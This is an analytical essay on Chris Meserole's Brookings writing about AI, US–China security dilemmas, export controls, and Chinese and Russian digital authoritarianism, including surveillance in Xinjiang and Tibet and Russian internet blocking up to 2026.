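# Chris Meserole's Brookings work on AI, China and digital authoritarianism

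## Meserole's start at Brookings and his 2018 essays on AI

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, from 2015 to 2023. He wrote there about how artificial intelligence affects relations between the United States and China, and about digital authoritarianism, in which authoritarian governments use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. Since October 2023 he has led the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which leading AI companies work together on the safety of their most capable models.

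Much of the interest of Meserole's Brookings work comes from his present post. In June 2026 he testified about AI and cybersecurity to a US House subcommittee. Hendrix (2026) transcribed the hearing in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Meserole warned that foreign actors can copy the abilities of American models by training their own models on the outputs. He also said that he had not come to advocate particular policies, though at Brookings he had done so under his own name on closely related questions about which technologies should cross borders and on what terms.

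### Training and posts

Meserole earned his first degree at Harvard in 2002, master's degrees in divinity and theology at Yale in 2009 and 2010, and a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2017. His April 2020 CV lists his doctoral fields as comparative politics and political methodology. The methods he lists include network analysis, Bayesian inference and interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose workings people can understand.

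Meserole joined Brookings as a pre-doctoral fellow in 2015 and became a fellow in its Foreign Policy programme in 2017. According to his January 2021 CV, he became deputy director of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2019 and its director of research and policy in 2020. He was therefore deputy director when Brookings published his best-known paper there, the 2019 brief "Exporting Digital Authoritarianism".

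Meserole became director between mid-September 2022 and late June 2023. *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's printed record of a hearing on 13 September 2022, still listed him as director of research. Economist Impact's press release *Debating the Digital Future* named him as director on 22 June 2023.

Brookings established the initiative in 2018 to advance the responsible governance of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Chris Meserole*. It supported research across the institution on subjects including algorithmic discrimination, global inequality and the legitimacy of democratic government. Brookings says in *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* that the initiative also brings together technology and policy leaders. Much of Meserole's own work within the initiative concerned China and surveillance,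 which were only part of its programme.

### Machine learning and the cost of surveillance

Meserole's October 2018 Brookings primer, *What is machine learning*, explained the technical change that underlies much of that work. Older programs followed rules written by a programmer, while machine learning programs estimate probabilities from examples. The most successful type is the deep neural network, which consists of many simple units in layers.

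Meserole used face detection as his example. Units in the network's first layer respond to lines and curves. Those in the next layer combine lines and curves into corners and circles, and later layers combine these into a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye, and then into two eyes and a nose. The last layer estimates the likelihood that the picture contains a face. A researcher supplies the pictures and sets the number of layers and units, but doesn't specify which shapes to look for. The algorithm guesses what each unit should respond to, checks how well the guesses work, adjusts them and repeats the process many times.

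To recognise a particular person, engineers train a network to convert each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Software can then compare a face from a street camera with millions of identity photographs and return the closest match.

In *Wars of None*, Meserole (2018) reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, was working on a product to identify people and objects across 100,000 live camera feeds at once. Software saves labour by doing this watching for the price of computing. If one guard can watch ten screens, 100,000 feeds would need 10,000 guards at any moment, and 30,000 over three daily shifts.

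The primer also explains that a network reproduces the biases in its training data and does badly on cases missing from that data, and that a few stickers can stop it from recognising a stop sign. A surveillance system that confuses members of a group that was rare in its training data will send the police to the wrong people.

Some of the primer's other judgements have dated. Meserole thought there was probably a limit to how intelligent language systems could become if they relied on statistical models, and he found the doubts of sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Judea Pearl "at least somewhat compelling". Eight years later, in the hearing that Hendrix transcribed, he told Congress that AI models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. His main practical point has held up better. He argued that governments did not need to settle how intelligent machine learning might become,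 because the algorithms of 2018 were already enough to change economies and politics. Face recognition, for example, was useful to the police without any further breakthrough.

Deep packet inspection, which appears in the 2019 brief, monitors internet traffic much as cameras monitor physical space. Data cross a network in small packets, each with a header containing the addresses and a body containing the content. An ordinary router needs only the header to pass a packet on. Deep packet inspection equipment also reads the body, compares it with a list of forbidden words or known patterns, and lets the packet through, logs it, slows it or blocks it. Encryption hides the content from this equipment, but the operator can still see where most traffic is going and can block a whole service.

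### From counterinsurgency to control

In *Wars of None*, published on the website Lawfare on 1 July 2018, Meserole tried to work out how cheap surveillance would affect rebellions. He began from *Small Wars, Big Data*, a book in which Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro argue that rebels and governments compete mainly for information. Rebels hide among civilians, so a government cannot defeat them until civilians reveal who and where they are. The three authors compared the spread of mobile phone networks in Iraq with records of attacks. Phones appeared to reduce the violence, because they let civilians pass on tips easily and at little risk.

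Meserole then asked what would happen if cameras with face recognition replaced the tip line. A government that wants information from civilians can try to win them over, or it can use force. He described a third way, the "big brother" approach, which bypasses civilians because a state that can recognise and track everyone has little need of informants. He pointed to two early versions. The American company Anduril was building an electronic border wall in Texas, and after deadly attacks in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, the Chinese authorities had responded with face recognition and mass surveillance.

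The Iraqi evidence only partly supports this argument. An informant can identify a neighbour as a rebel, but a camera shows only where the neighbour went, so the state has to guess at loyalty from travel, contacts or worship. Such guesses cast suspicion on many people who have done nothing. The essay treats Xinjiang as a case of counterinsurgency and does not discuss how the system affected the people living under it, which Meserole addressed later in testimony.

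He thought technology could favour either rebels or governments. If cheap drones and free software spread widely, rebels might gain. If AI rewarded scale, the advantage would go to governments with access to the products and infrastructure of a great power such as the United States or China. He expected both, with insurgencies growing stronger in weak states and having less room everywhere else. His point about access connects directly to the 2019 brief, because it implies that the reach of surveillance depends on what the great powers are willing to sell.

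Meserole's partner on that brief was Alina Polyakova, then a fellow in Brookings' Center on the United States and Europe. The earliest joint article on his CV is "Disinformation Wars", published by *Foreign Policy* in May 2018 and reissued by Brookings as *The West is ill-prepared for the wave of "deep fakes"*. They argued that European measures against Russian disinformation, such as fact-checking and media literacy, addressed past techniques. Apps such as FakeApp and Lyrebird already let anyone with a computer or smartphone make deep fakes, which are hard to tell from authentic images and video. They expected detection software to struggle to keep up, because in a common method of forgery one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, until the fakes pass.

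Meserole and Polyakova wanted governments to fund research on AI and information warfare together, to work with the developers of decentralised applications before they grew large, and to regulate the market in online advertising and personal data. They wrote much more about how easily anyone could forge video than about how well it persuades people, so the article is weaker on the effects of disinformation. It brought Russia into the later work, along with the idea that an authoritarian state can use digital tools to manipulate people abroad as well as to watch them at home.

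### AI and the security dilemma

Meserole's most developed argument of 2018 concerned the security dilemma between great powers, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Because each is unsure what the other intends and what its forces can do, both arm as a precaution and see the other's arming as a threat.

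In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that new weapons worsen the security dilemma by adding two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about how the weapons will be used. In the 1930s the major powers all knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how armies would combine them until Germany overran Poland and France. The second is about how powerful the weapons will become. In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would build stronger nuclear missiles.

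AI brings both. It is a component of many weapons rather than a weapon in itself, and armed forces were already building it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, with effects on battle that no one could predict. Its future strength was even harder to judge. Meserole reasoned that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that each had improved at a fairly regular exponential rate. Forecasts would therefore work over short periods but fail over long ones, when a new type of algorithm or computer might upset them. A military planner in Washington or Beijing therefore had to fear both a rival who used ordinary AI in a surprising way and one who built much better AI.

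Meserole's 2026 testimony gives some support to the short-range part of that claim. He said that the newest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws was in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier. This evidence covers only one field and rests on his own judgement.

To reduce uncertainty about use, he proposed that armed forces run war games and show new tactics in public. His example was a June 2018 display in which China's navy tested a fleet of more than 50 drones. Such a display could also raise a rival's estimate of the navy's capability, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an American planner thinks the Chinese navy is equally likely to be able to coordinate 10, 50 or 200 drones, an average of about 87. If the navy then shows 50, the planner can rule out 10 but not 200, because a navy may hide its best equipment. If a navy with 200 drones would be just as likely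 to show 50 as a navy with only 50, the two remaining possibilities are still equally likely, and the average rises to 125.

The planner now knows more and has more to fear. A display shows the least a rival can do, but the planner would be reassured only by knowing the most it can do, which usually requires inspection or an agreed limit. Each side can still learn from displays how the other might fight, which is all Meserole claimed. Displays would ease the dilemma only if the planner had imagined something worse and had reason to believe the display showed everything the rival could do.

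Uncertainty about future development was the harder problem, because private companies with suppliers in many countries were producing most AI. Here Meserole turned to export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technology to foreign buyers. A government typically lists the items, requires sellers to obtain a licence, and refuses the licence for some countries, customers or uses. He set out three policies that the United States and China could adopt:

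- Full cooperation would combine open trade in commercial AI with joint bodies to monitor military uses. Meserole called it a non-starter, since neither country trusted the other enough to depend on its technology.
- Full competition would put strict controls on AI hardware and software. He thought the cost of separating the two economies too high. It would also deepen the dilemma, because trade lets each side see what the other can make.
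- Partial cooperation and competition would restrict selected items and open channels between the two governments for sharing information about them. He judged this the "least worst option".

Without a rule for choosing what to restrict, the third policy's controls would be arbitrary. Meserole suggested distinguishing between using AI and producing it, with fairly free trade in applications and strict controls on the hardware needed to make them. He named quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells.

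Meserole's proposal is weakest on how the governments would share information. By his own account, controls on hardware close off a source of knowledge about the items that matter most, so the governments would have to give each other that knowledge. He did not say what they would disclose or how either could check it, and the distrust that ruled out full cooperation would affect these exchanges too. The controls would also fall unevenly, because the United States and its allies led in advanced chips. China could reasonably see them as an attempt to hold it back, which is the reaction that drives a security dilemma.

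American policy later moved towards the restrictive half of the proposal. In October 2022 the United States limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Those chips were mostly graphics processors and similar designs, descended from hardware already in wide use in 2018, rather than the more exotic machines Meserole had singled out. Even so, his distinction between producing AI and using it fits the policy well. He later organised an unofficial version of the channel himself, a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security.

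## The 2019 brief "Exporting digital authoritarianism"

Alina Polyakova, Meserole's co-author, was the founding director of Brookings' Project on Global Democracy and Emerging Technology. She also led the Democracy Working Group in the Foreign Policy programme. Before joining Brookings, she worked on Europe and Eurasia at the Atlantic Council and wrote a book on the rise of far-right parties in Europe.

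In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole defined digital authoritarianism by its aim, "to surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations", a definition that covers both a camera network in a Chinese city and a Russian disinformation campaign in Europe. Their central claim was that China and Russia had each developed a distinct model and begun to export it. China's model relied on advanced equipment for censorship and surveillance, while Russia's cheaper model relied on laws, pressure on companies and disinformation.

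The brief opens with a January 2010 speech in which Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, argued that the spread of communications technology would lead to more freedom and democracy. Polyakova and Meserole thought China and Russia had since learned to use the same technology to reduce freedom.

### The Chinese model

A 1996 government order put the internet in China under state authority when only 150,000 Chinese people were online. By 1997, foreign journalists were writing about the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering and monitoring the internet within its borders. By 2019, more than sixty agencies oversaw the Chinese web. In the first three weeks of that year, the government shut down over 700 websites and 9,000 mobile apps, some of them owned by Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies. The Communist Party tolerated some criticism, but the authorities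 frequently detained dissidents for their social media posts.

Surveillance of physical space grew at the same time. In 2005 two ministries launched SkyNet, a national network of cameras. Beijing had 800,000 cameras by 2010, and in 2015 the city's police said cameras covered the whole city. A second programme, Sharp Eyes, began in 2015 with the goal of covering all public spaces and leading industries by 2020. It also enlisted residents, who could use smartphone apps to watch camera feeds and report suspicious behaviour. Polyakova and Meserole called the 2020 goal far-fetched but thought the programme's reach extraordinary.

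"Exporting digital authoritarianism" argued that China would need AI to identify and track people across its surveillance network. Three Chinese AI companies, SenseTime, Yitu and Megvii, received over $2 billion in government-initiated investment in 2018. That year, face recognition software picked out a suspected fugitive among 60,000 people at a concert in Jiangxi province, and police arrested him within minutes. The arrest shows that the software can work, but not how often it makes mistakes. If it had wrongly flagged one concertgoer in every 1,000, police would also have had to check about 60 innocent people.

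The Chinese government also wanted to join online and offline records. In 2014 it announced a national social credit system, due by 2020, that would reward the trustworthy and restrict everyone else. Polyakova and Meserole wrote that a single score combining bank data, hospital records, movements and online activity was "still more an aspiration than a reality", although many Western accounts described the system as already working. They worried that the plan encouraged officials to build tools for judging people without due process.

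The brief presented Xinjiang as the proving ground, because the authorities there used many of these tools together against the Uyghur population. The authors feared that China would sell abroad what it had developed there. They argued that Chinese exports had changed in two ways. Companies such as Huawei and Hikvision now designed their own good products instead of making cheap copies, and the government had come to value technology sales for foreign policy as well as for income. It promoted these sales through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme for financing infrastructure abroad.

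Polyakova and Meserole cited a count of at least 18 countries using Chinese systems and described several of those countries. Ethiopia's security services had used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor opposition activists and journalists. Venezuela had hired ZTE to build a national identity card, a payment system and a database linking people's transactions to their social media accounts.

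Ecuador was the clearest example in "Exporting digital authoritarianism" of how a purchase can turn into repression. China supplied the surveillance capacity, but Ecuador's government decided how to use it. The government had 4,300 cameras, and their footage also went to the intelligence services. A camera that helps the police find a thief can also help an intelligence officer follow a journalist, so the risk of repression depends on who receives the footage and whether a court or parliament can check what they do with it.

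### The Russian model

In 2019 Russians could still use Facebook, Twitter and Google, all of which China blocked. Their government relied more on monitoring the internet and intimidating the companies that ran it than on filtering it.

Russia's main surveillance tool was SORM, which copies telephone and internet traffic to the security services. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, developed it to monitor telephone calls. The Russian government began to adapt it for the internet in 1998, and by 2015 a third version covered all telecommunications. Providers must install SORM equipment on their networks, which sends one copy of the data to the intended recipient and another to the Federal Security Service (FSB). The provider does not know which data the FSB has taken.

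SORM does not stop a message from arriving, and the FSB cannot read its copy if the sender has encrypted the message. The government tried to get around encryption with the Yarovaya amendments of 2016, which required telecom companies, social media platforms and messaging services to store user data for up to three years and to give the FSB access to encrypted communications. Other laws banned anonymous accounts and let the authorities block "undesirable" or "extremist" material. Polyakova and Meserole acknowledged that little was known about how the intelligence agencies used the stored data, but thought that collecting it was enough to intimidate companies and civil society groups.

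Telegram, a messaging app founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov, refused to comply, and in April 2018 the government tried to block it. Blocking a service then meant cutting off the IP addresses of its servers. Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon and Google cloud addresses that many other businesses also used. Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, blocked at least 18 million addresses, which disrupted banks, transport and news sites, but Telegram kept working. Polyakova and Meserole took the failure as a sign that Russia's power over the internet was limited.

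Polyakova and Meserole called Russian surveillance low-tech, which fits some of their own evidence poorly. Moscow had about 170,000 cameras, at least 105,000 of which used face recognition from the Russian company NTechLab. The label fit Russia's internet controls better, but it would soon be out of date. On 1 May 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed the sovereign internet law, which was meant to let the authorities cut the country or a region off from the global internet while keeping domestic services running. It required providers to install equipment that blocks banned sites automatically, and it allowed Roskomnadzor to take central control in a crisis. Polyakova and Meserole expected the law to be "costly if not impossible" to carry out because Russia's network had so many connections to the rest of the world.

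Russian exports went mainly to former Soviet states. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan all had systems modelled on SORM, and two Russian companies, Protei and Peter-Service, supplied much of the equipment. Protei also had customers in the Middle East and Latin America. A sale does not prove that the buyer has adopted Russia's way of governing. Peter-Service had customers in Georgia, for example, which "Exporting digital authoritarianism" lists among the few former Soviet republics that had not adopted parts of the Russian model.

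Disinformation was the export with the widest reach. Russia tested its techniques at home and then used them abroad, openly through the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik and covertly on social media. Russia tried to divide other societies, while China mostly tried to improve its own image or silence criticism.

Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might prove more adaptable than the Chinese one because far more countries resemble Russia than China in money, skills and computing resources. A government can copy a Russian law, pressure a few providers and attach interception equipment to its existing network without a national firewall or a large technology industry. But they also wrote that mass surveillance was so expensive that Russia preferred to improve SORM's targeting.

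### The five recommendations

The brief ends with five proposals for the United States and other democracies:

- Export controls would deny China the advanced processors and sensors that only Western companies made. The United States and Europe would have to agree on a list of parts and find out which buyers were putting them into surveillance systems, since many of the same parts have ordinary uses.
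- Targeted sanctions would punish companies that supply "digital authoritarian" regimes, meaning those that routinely and purposefully use mass surveillance without adequate safeguards. Washington would need a test of what counts as adequate, and would have to apply it to suppliers in Europe, Israel and the United States itself.
- A democratic model of digital governance would give buyers an alternative to Chinese systems, with protection for civil liberties. Western suppliers would have to compete on price, and probably on finance as well.
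- A code of conduct would set procedures for dealing with manipulation on social media, common terms of use across platforms and shared rules on personal data. Rival companies would have to accept the same terms, and the United States and Europe would have to narrow their differences over privacy.
- Public awareness programmes would teach young people to judge information critically. Governments would have to pay for them and find out whether they worked. A year earlier the same authors had criticised media literacy as a response to outdated forms of disinformation, and the brief does not explain why they now expected more of it.

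Meserole had already proposed strict controls on hardware in his 2018 essay on the security dilemma, to make relations between the United States and China more stable. The export controls in the 2019 brief were meant to limit repression, which might require a different list of restricted goods. Camera sensors, for example, are very important to police but barely affect the military balance. Controls on Western chips would also do little about the Russian model, because laws, threats and false stories need hardly any advanced hardware.

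Polyakova put more weight on what democracies could do for themselves when she discussed the brief on an Australian podcast. According to Munro's (2019) summary in *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism, with Alina Polyakova*, she argued that the West should defend the democratic part of the digital world as an asset, and that it was more resilient than people thought.

### Supply or demand

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, challenged the idea that China was driving the spread of digital authoritarianism. In *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, Weiss (2020) argued that local politics shapes the demand for surveillance technology, and how governments use it, more than Chinese strategy does. Saudi Arabia, for example, had bought from American, British and Japanese companies as well as from Huawei. Tanzanian officials admired China's control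 of social media, but their president suspended a large Chinese-backed port project because he thought its terms were exploitative.

Weiss also read the Ecuadorian case differently. Ecuador installed its Chinese system in 2011. A new administration took office in 2017 and began to investigate abuses of the system and opened its records to *The New York Times*. Weiss was interested in how voters and institutions had limited surveillance that an earlier government had bought.

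Her most important objection is that governments that buy surveillance systems may already have intended to repress their opponents. If repression rises after the purchase, the cause may be the technology or that earlier intention. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare buyers with similar governments that considered the technology and declined it, and estimate what the buyers would have done with informers and wiretaps alone. Polyakova and Meserole made no such comparison. Their examples show what governments bought and how some of them used it.

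The brief answers part of the criticism. It describes China as the preferred supplier of illiberal regimes that were already looking for surveillance systems, and so acknowledges local demand. Its proposed sanctions cover Western suppliers. An endnote leaves open whether China sees technology mainly as a means of strategic gain, but the main text is less cautious and presents exports as a way for China to gain leverage over the West.

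The disagreement matters most for policy. If a determined government can turn to another seller, controls aimed at China will mostly just change who supplies the cameras. The controls would do more if Chinese prices and loans were letting governments buy systems they could not otherwise afford. Weiss accepted that Chinese financing had helped the technology spread. She is more convincing than the brief on motives, because the brief offers little evidence that Chinese strategy explains particular sales. The brief's warning about capacity still stands, because Ecuador's intelligence services received the footage, whatever China intended.

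In *Is Russia getting its model for digital authoritarianism from China?*, published on the website Global Voices, Noubel interviewed Maria Repnikova, who studies political communication in China and Russia. Repnikova saw more differences than similarities in how the two governments managed the internet. China had more staff and better technology, while Russia used cruder tools and aimed its best-known trolling operations at foreigners.

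Much of this agrees with Polyakova and Meserole, who also stressed that the models were distinct. Repnikova disagrees with them mainly about where Russian policy came from. They wrote that Russia had based its plans for a sovereign internet on China's model. She thought the Russian case for internet sovereignty had mostly developed at home, out of laws against extremism that the government first used on newspapers and broadcasters. On this view, Western governments could do little about Russian internet policy by acting against China.

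A later academic paper, Howells and Henry's *Varieties of digital authoritarianism analyzing Russia’s approach to internet governance* (2021), supports the brief's account of the Russian model. Howells and Henry compared how much of the internet Russia and China governed, how centrally they did so, and whether they acted in advance or reacted to events. They found Russia's approach less comprehensive and less consistent than China's, but thought its components might be easier to export. "Components" describes the brief's evidence better than "model" does, since that evidence concerns separate items such as SORM equipment and copied laws. Howells and Henry also asked whether Russia might converge with China.

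### Russian internet control since 2019

Since then Russia has moved a long way in that direction. Until 2019 each provider blocked the websites on Roskomnadzor's banned list in its own way, so the results varied. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) describes how the sovereign internet law replaced this arrangement with state-controlled filtering devices (TSPU, from the Russian initials) on providers' networks. When Roskomnadzor banned the Human Rights Watch website in April 2022, users of many networks lost access at the same time.

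The devices use deep packet inspection. According to *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a guide by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, they can recognise a messaging app by its traffic pattern. Moving to new addresses, which let Telegram evade blocking in 2018, is therefore less effective now. The devices operate alongside SORM, so the state can now both copy traffic and block it.

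The authorities have also learned to switch off most of the internet in a chosen area. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a report by the Warsaw research centre OSW, counts 69 shutdowns in May 2025 and 655 in June. Officials usually cited the threat of Ukrainian drones. From September 2025 they kept a "whitelist" of approved sites available during shutdowns. Virtual private networks (VPNs) get round ordinary blocks by sending encrypted traffic through a server elsewhere, but they do not help against a whitelist, because the network drops everything not on it. Mediazona reported that central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026.

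Polyakova and Meserole had described this ability to isolate a region while keeping chosen services running as something the Russian government had wanted since 2012. They were right about the aim but too sceptical that Russia could achieve it. They had some warning, since one of their endnotes mentions that by 2018 Roskomnadzor was testing ways to stop internet traffic while the FSB tested deep packet inspection. They could not have known how much more the government would be willing to sacrifice for control as a result of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

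Telegram is the most direct comparison with 2018. In August 2025 the Russian authorities began blocking voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, and on 10 February 2026 users started having trouble reaching Telegram at all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). Meduza's *‘Wake up already’* (2026) reported an estimate that one message in four was failing to arrive by mid-March. In June D'Ortona and colleagues wrote that most Russian users could no longer open the app without a VPN or another workaround.

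The government had also prepared a replacement, Max, a messenger made by the Russian company VK. Max has come preinstalled on new phones since September 2025, and schools and universities have had to use it. In July 2026 the main mobile carriers stopped charging for the data it uses (The Moscow Times, *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger*, 2026). Max reached 86.2 million people in June and overtook Telegram, according to figures cited by Проскура (*Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, 2026). Telegram's daily audience had fallen by half between January and May, according to BFM.ru (*Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут*, 2026).

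Even so, Russians have not abandoned Telegram. Сергеева (2026) reported in *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* that Max and Telegram together accounted for almost half of the 1.42 billion social media posts that Russian users published in September. A telecoms source quoted in Mediazona's guide also said that the filtering devices sometimes could not handle all the traffic, which let blocked services through. China built its controls while few people were online, whereas Russia is adding them to a network where people are used to foreign services and, in many cases, VPNs.

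Pressure on companies, which the brief put at the centre of the Russian model, has had mixed results. Apple has removed many VPN apps from its Russian store, and banks that refused to install SORM equipment lost their places on the whitelist. Telegram has resisted much longer. By December 2026 it owed more than 59 million roubles in overdue fines, according to ComNews' *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026). That is only about $700,000, and filtering has reduced the app's audience far more than fines have.

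These changes complicate the forecast that Russia's cheaper model might spread. Russia has moved beyond the mixture of laws and intimidation that the authors expected poorer governments to copy, which suggests it had relied on that mixture partly because it could not yet filter well. Filtering may also be more affordable than the brief implied. The Russian government plans by 2030 to multiply the capacity of its devices by two and a half, at a cost of about $186 million. Many middle-income countries could afford that, but they would also need engineers to run the system and enough power over their providers to get it installed.

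## Testimony on Chinese surveillance and the evidence on exports

After 2019 Meserole focused on China, especially on how surveillance affected religious life there. He testified to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF), an independent federal body, on 22 July 2020. On 13 September 2022 he testified to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights and the rule of law there.

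### How surveillance reached religion

In *USCIRF Virtual Hearing on Technological Surveillance of Religion in China*, Meserole (2020) described digital authoritarianism as a means of regime survival. Authoritarian leaders need to know what their elites and the public think, and who might organise against them. As data became cheaper to collect, store and analyse, governments with enough technical skill could track both public opinion and individuals. The 2019 brief also counted the manipulation of foreigners as digital authoritarianism. The 2020 definition left that out, so it fits China better than Russia.

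The Chinese Communist Party loosened its restrictions on religion in the early 1980s but continued to see many religious communities as a threat, particularly those with ties abroad. It could repress public worship, while worship at home was harder to detect. Meserole listed four things that digital technology had brought within the party's reach:

- Religious organisations: cameras and microphones in mosques, churches and temples let the authorities punish individuals without closing the building. They shut down a popular Beijing church after it refused to install cameras. In Xinjiang, phone locations, vehicle locations and checkpoint logs could reveal secret meetings.
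- Religious identities: companies such as CloudWalk trained software on pictures of minorities, so that it could estimate whether a person on camera belonged to one.
- Religious practices: the Sharp Eyes programme extended video monitoring into places where the police had lacked the staff to watch.
- Religious beliefs: the authorities could read messages on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and make people install software that logged what they stored or opened on their phones. Officials had detained people merely for texting verses of the Quran.

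Meserole thought the software for classifying minorities was probably inaccurate, but police across China were using it. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person in 1,000 in a city is Uyghur, and the software flags 90% of Uyghurs and 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 passers-by, it would flag 90 Uyghurs and 4,995 other people, so fewer than one alert in fifty would be right. The police can tolerate this because checking an identity card takes little effort. More accurate software would flag far fewer people by mistake, but it would also make it easier to single out Uyghurs.

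His account of Sharp Eyes is less well supported. Meserole said that authorised residents could view feeds from smartphones and smart televisions, including those in private homes. In CSET's *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, Dahlia Peterson, a researcher at the Georgetown University centre, wrote that residents of the pilot city of Linyi watched public camera feeds on televisions and could report a crime by pressing a button on the remote control. Her account shows mass participation in surveillance, but it does not show that the televisions filmed their owners.

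### From Tibet to Xinjiang

Meserole traced the system in Xinjiang to methods that the party official Chen Quanguo had used in Tibet. Beijing had introduced grid policing before the 2008 Olympics. From 2011 Chen divided Tibetan towns and cities into cells, each with a police unit that could see video and communications feeds from its area. Tibetans had to register with internet providers under their real names. Reported protests and self-immolations fell, which Meserole attributed to surveillance. But Chen had also greatly increased the number of police units and party offices, so the fall is only weak evidence that the cameras themselves worked.

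Xinjiang had seen serious violence before Chen arrived. Polyakova and Meserole recounted in 2019 that riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed more than 150 people in 2009, and that suicide bombers killed over 30 civilians there in May 2014. That month the national police ministry began a "Strike Hard" campaign, and arrests in Xinjiang doubled within the year.

Chen became the region's party secretary in August 2016 and built a similar grid with newer technology. Buses had to carry cameras, and private vehicles had to carry satellite navigation equipment that revealed their location. Police took DNA samples and scanned irises at checkpoints. In 2017 Chen commissioned the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine the data.

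The platform links a person's identity card to physical details such as face, height and blood type, and tracks the person's card, phone and vehicle. According to CSET, the platform flags lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity, driving someone else's car or using WhatsApp. At malls and mosques, people walk through "data doors", which resemble airport metal detectors but also recognise faces and collect identifying numbers from phones. The platform then alerts officers, who can stop, question or detain the person.

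The law did little to limit this. Meserole told USCIRF that regulations against extremism were often deliberately vague, so officials could search the data they already had for something that justified internment. He cited an estimate that 10% of Uyghurs had passed through the camps, where they suffered forced labour, rape and forced sterilisation.

The Chinese government presents its policies as a response to terrorism and religious extremism. It acknowledged the camps but insisted they were solely educational, describing them as vocational centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills. It has also said that religion must adapt to modern China and resist foreign infiltration. Terrorist attacks did occur, but they do not explain why officials detained people for possessing recordings of the Quran. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported severe violations in Xinjiang that might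 amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected the report as disinformation.

The surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet needed many police officers and checkpoints, which also complicates Meserole's early idea that software would do the work of watching people cheaply. Emile Dirks, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told the 2022 hearing that police and other officials still visited members of banned faiths at home to look for signs of worship and collect information for their databases. Dirks also estimated that police had taken between 919,000 and 1.2 million DNA samples in Tibet since June 2016, covering a quarter to a third of the population.

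### Private faith and the routes abroad

In the record published by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, Meserole argued that digital surveillance had removed an old limit on religious persecution. Earlier states could seldom regulate private worship because policing it cost too much, which was partly why religious communities in China survived Mao's rule and grew again afterwards. Now location data could expose a secret congregation, and scanning software on a phone or a company's servers could detect a picture of the Dalai Lama. People who knew this might give up private worship even when nobody was watching.

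Meserole had described most of these techniques in 2020. The main change since then was legal. Rules that took effect in March 2022 barred foreign organisations from publishing religious material online and required registered Chinese ones to get a licence to stream religious services. The police and state security ministries helped issue the rules, which gave them a formal role in overseeing religion.

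He explained to the commission how the state could enforce them. When someone types in a website's name, the browser looks up the server's address in a database of domain names. The state can keep an unlicensed church out of that database. If the church uses WeChat instead, the company becomes responsible for censoring it, and may remove more than the government would because it is unsure what officials will tolerate.

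Meserole's evidence is stronger on what the Chinese state could detect than on how often it did so. His written statement conceded that China was far from eliminating unlicensed religious activity, and Peterson found that incompatible databases and poor sharing between departments hampered Chinese surveillance. Meserole also credited a "digital wall" of cameras, drones and sensors with reducing successful escapes from Tibet to Nepal by 97%, but it is impossible to tell from that figure how much of the drop was due to technology rather than border patrols or travel restrictions. Fear of being watched may still account for much of the surveillance's effect, since people can fear a system even if it is unreliable.

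He then described three ways in which Chinese practices endangered religious freedom abroad. The first was direct surveillance of emigrants. In 2019 Chinese hackers used a previously unknown flaw in Apple's software to take control of the iPhones of Uyghurs abroad who opened a website. Such a flaw would also have been valuable against a foreign leader, so Meserole took its use on a small diaspora as a sign of how much the authorities cared about that group. Clergy in China had also asked their congregations not to use WeChat with Christians in the United States.

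The second was the sale of equipment, with Iran as the main example. After the mass protests of 2009, Iran bought a system from ZTE that could monitor telephone calls and inspect nearly all internet traffic. It later bought video surveillance from Tiandy, another Chinese firm. An Iranian lawmaker said that the country could use China's experience with internet restrictions. Iran is a strong case because its government bought the equipment after a political crisis and openly treated China as a model.

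Meserole called the third route normalisation, meaning that China's example made digital repression of religion more acceptable elsewhere. He cited Saudi Arabia, which had targeted dissidents with Israeli surveillance tools and used American social media platforms. Saudi officials had said there was much to learn from China. This is his weakest case, because the Saudi government had its own reasons to watch dissidents and might have done so without a Chinese example. China was also not the only supplier. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, listed the United States, Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries among those active in the field.

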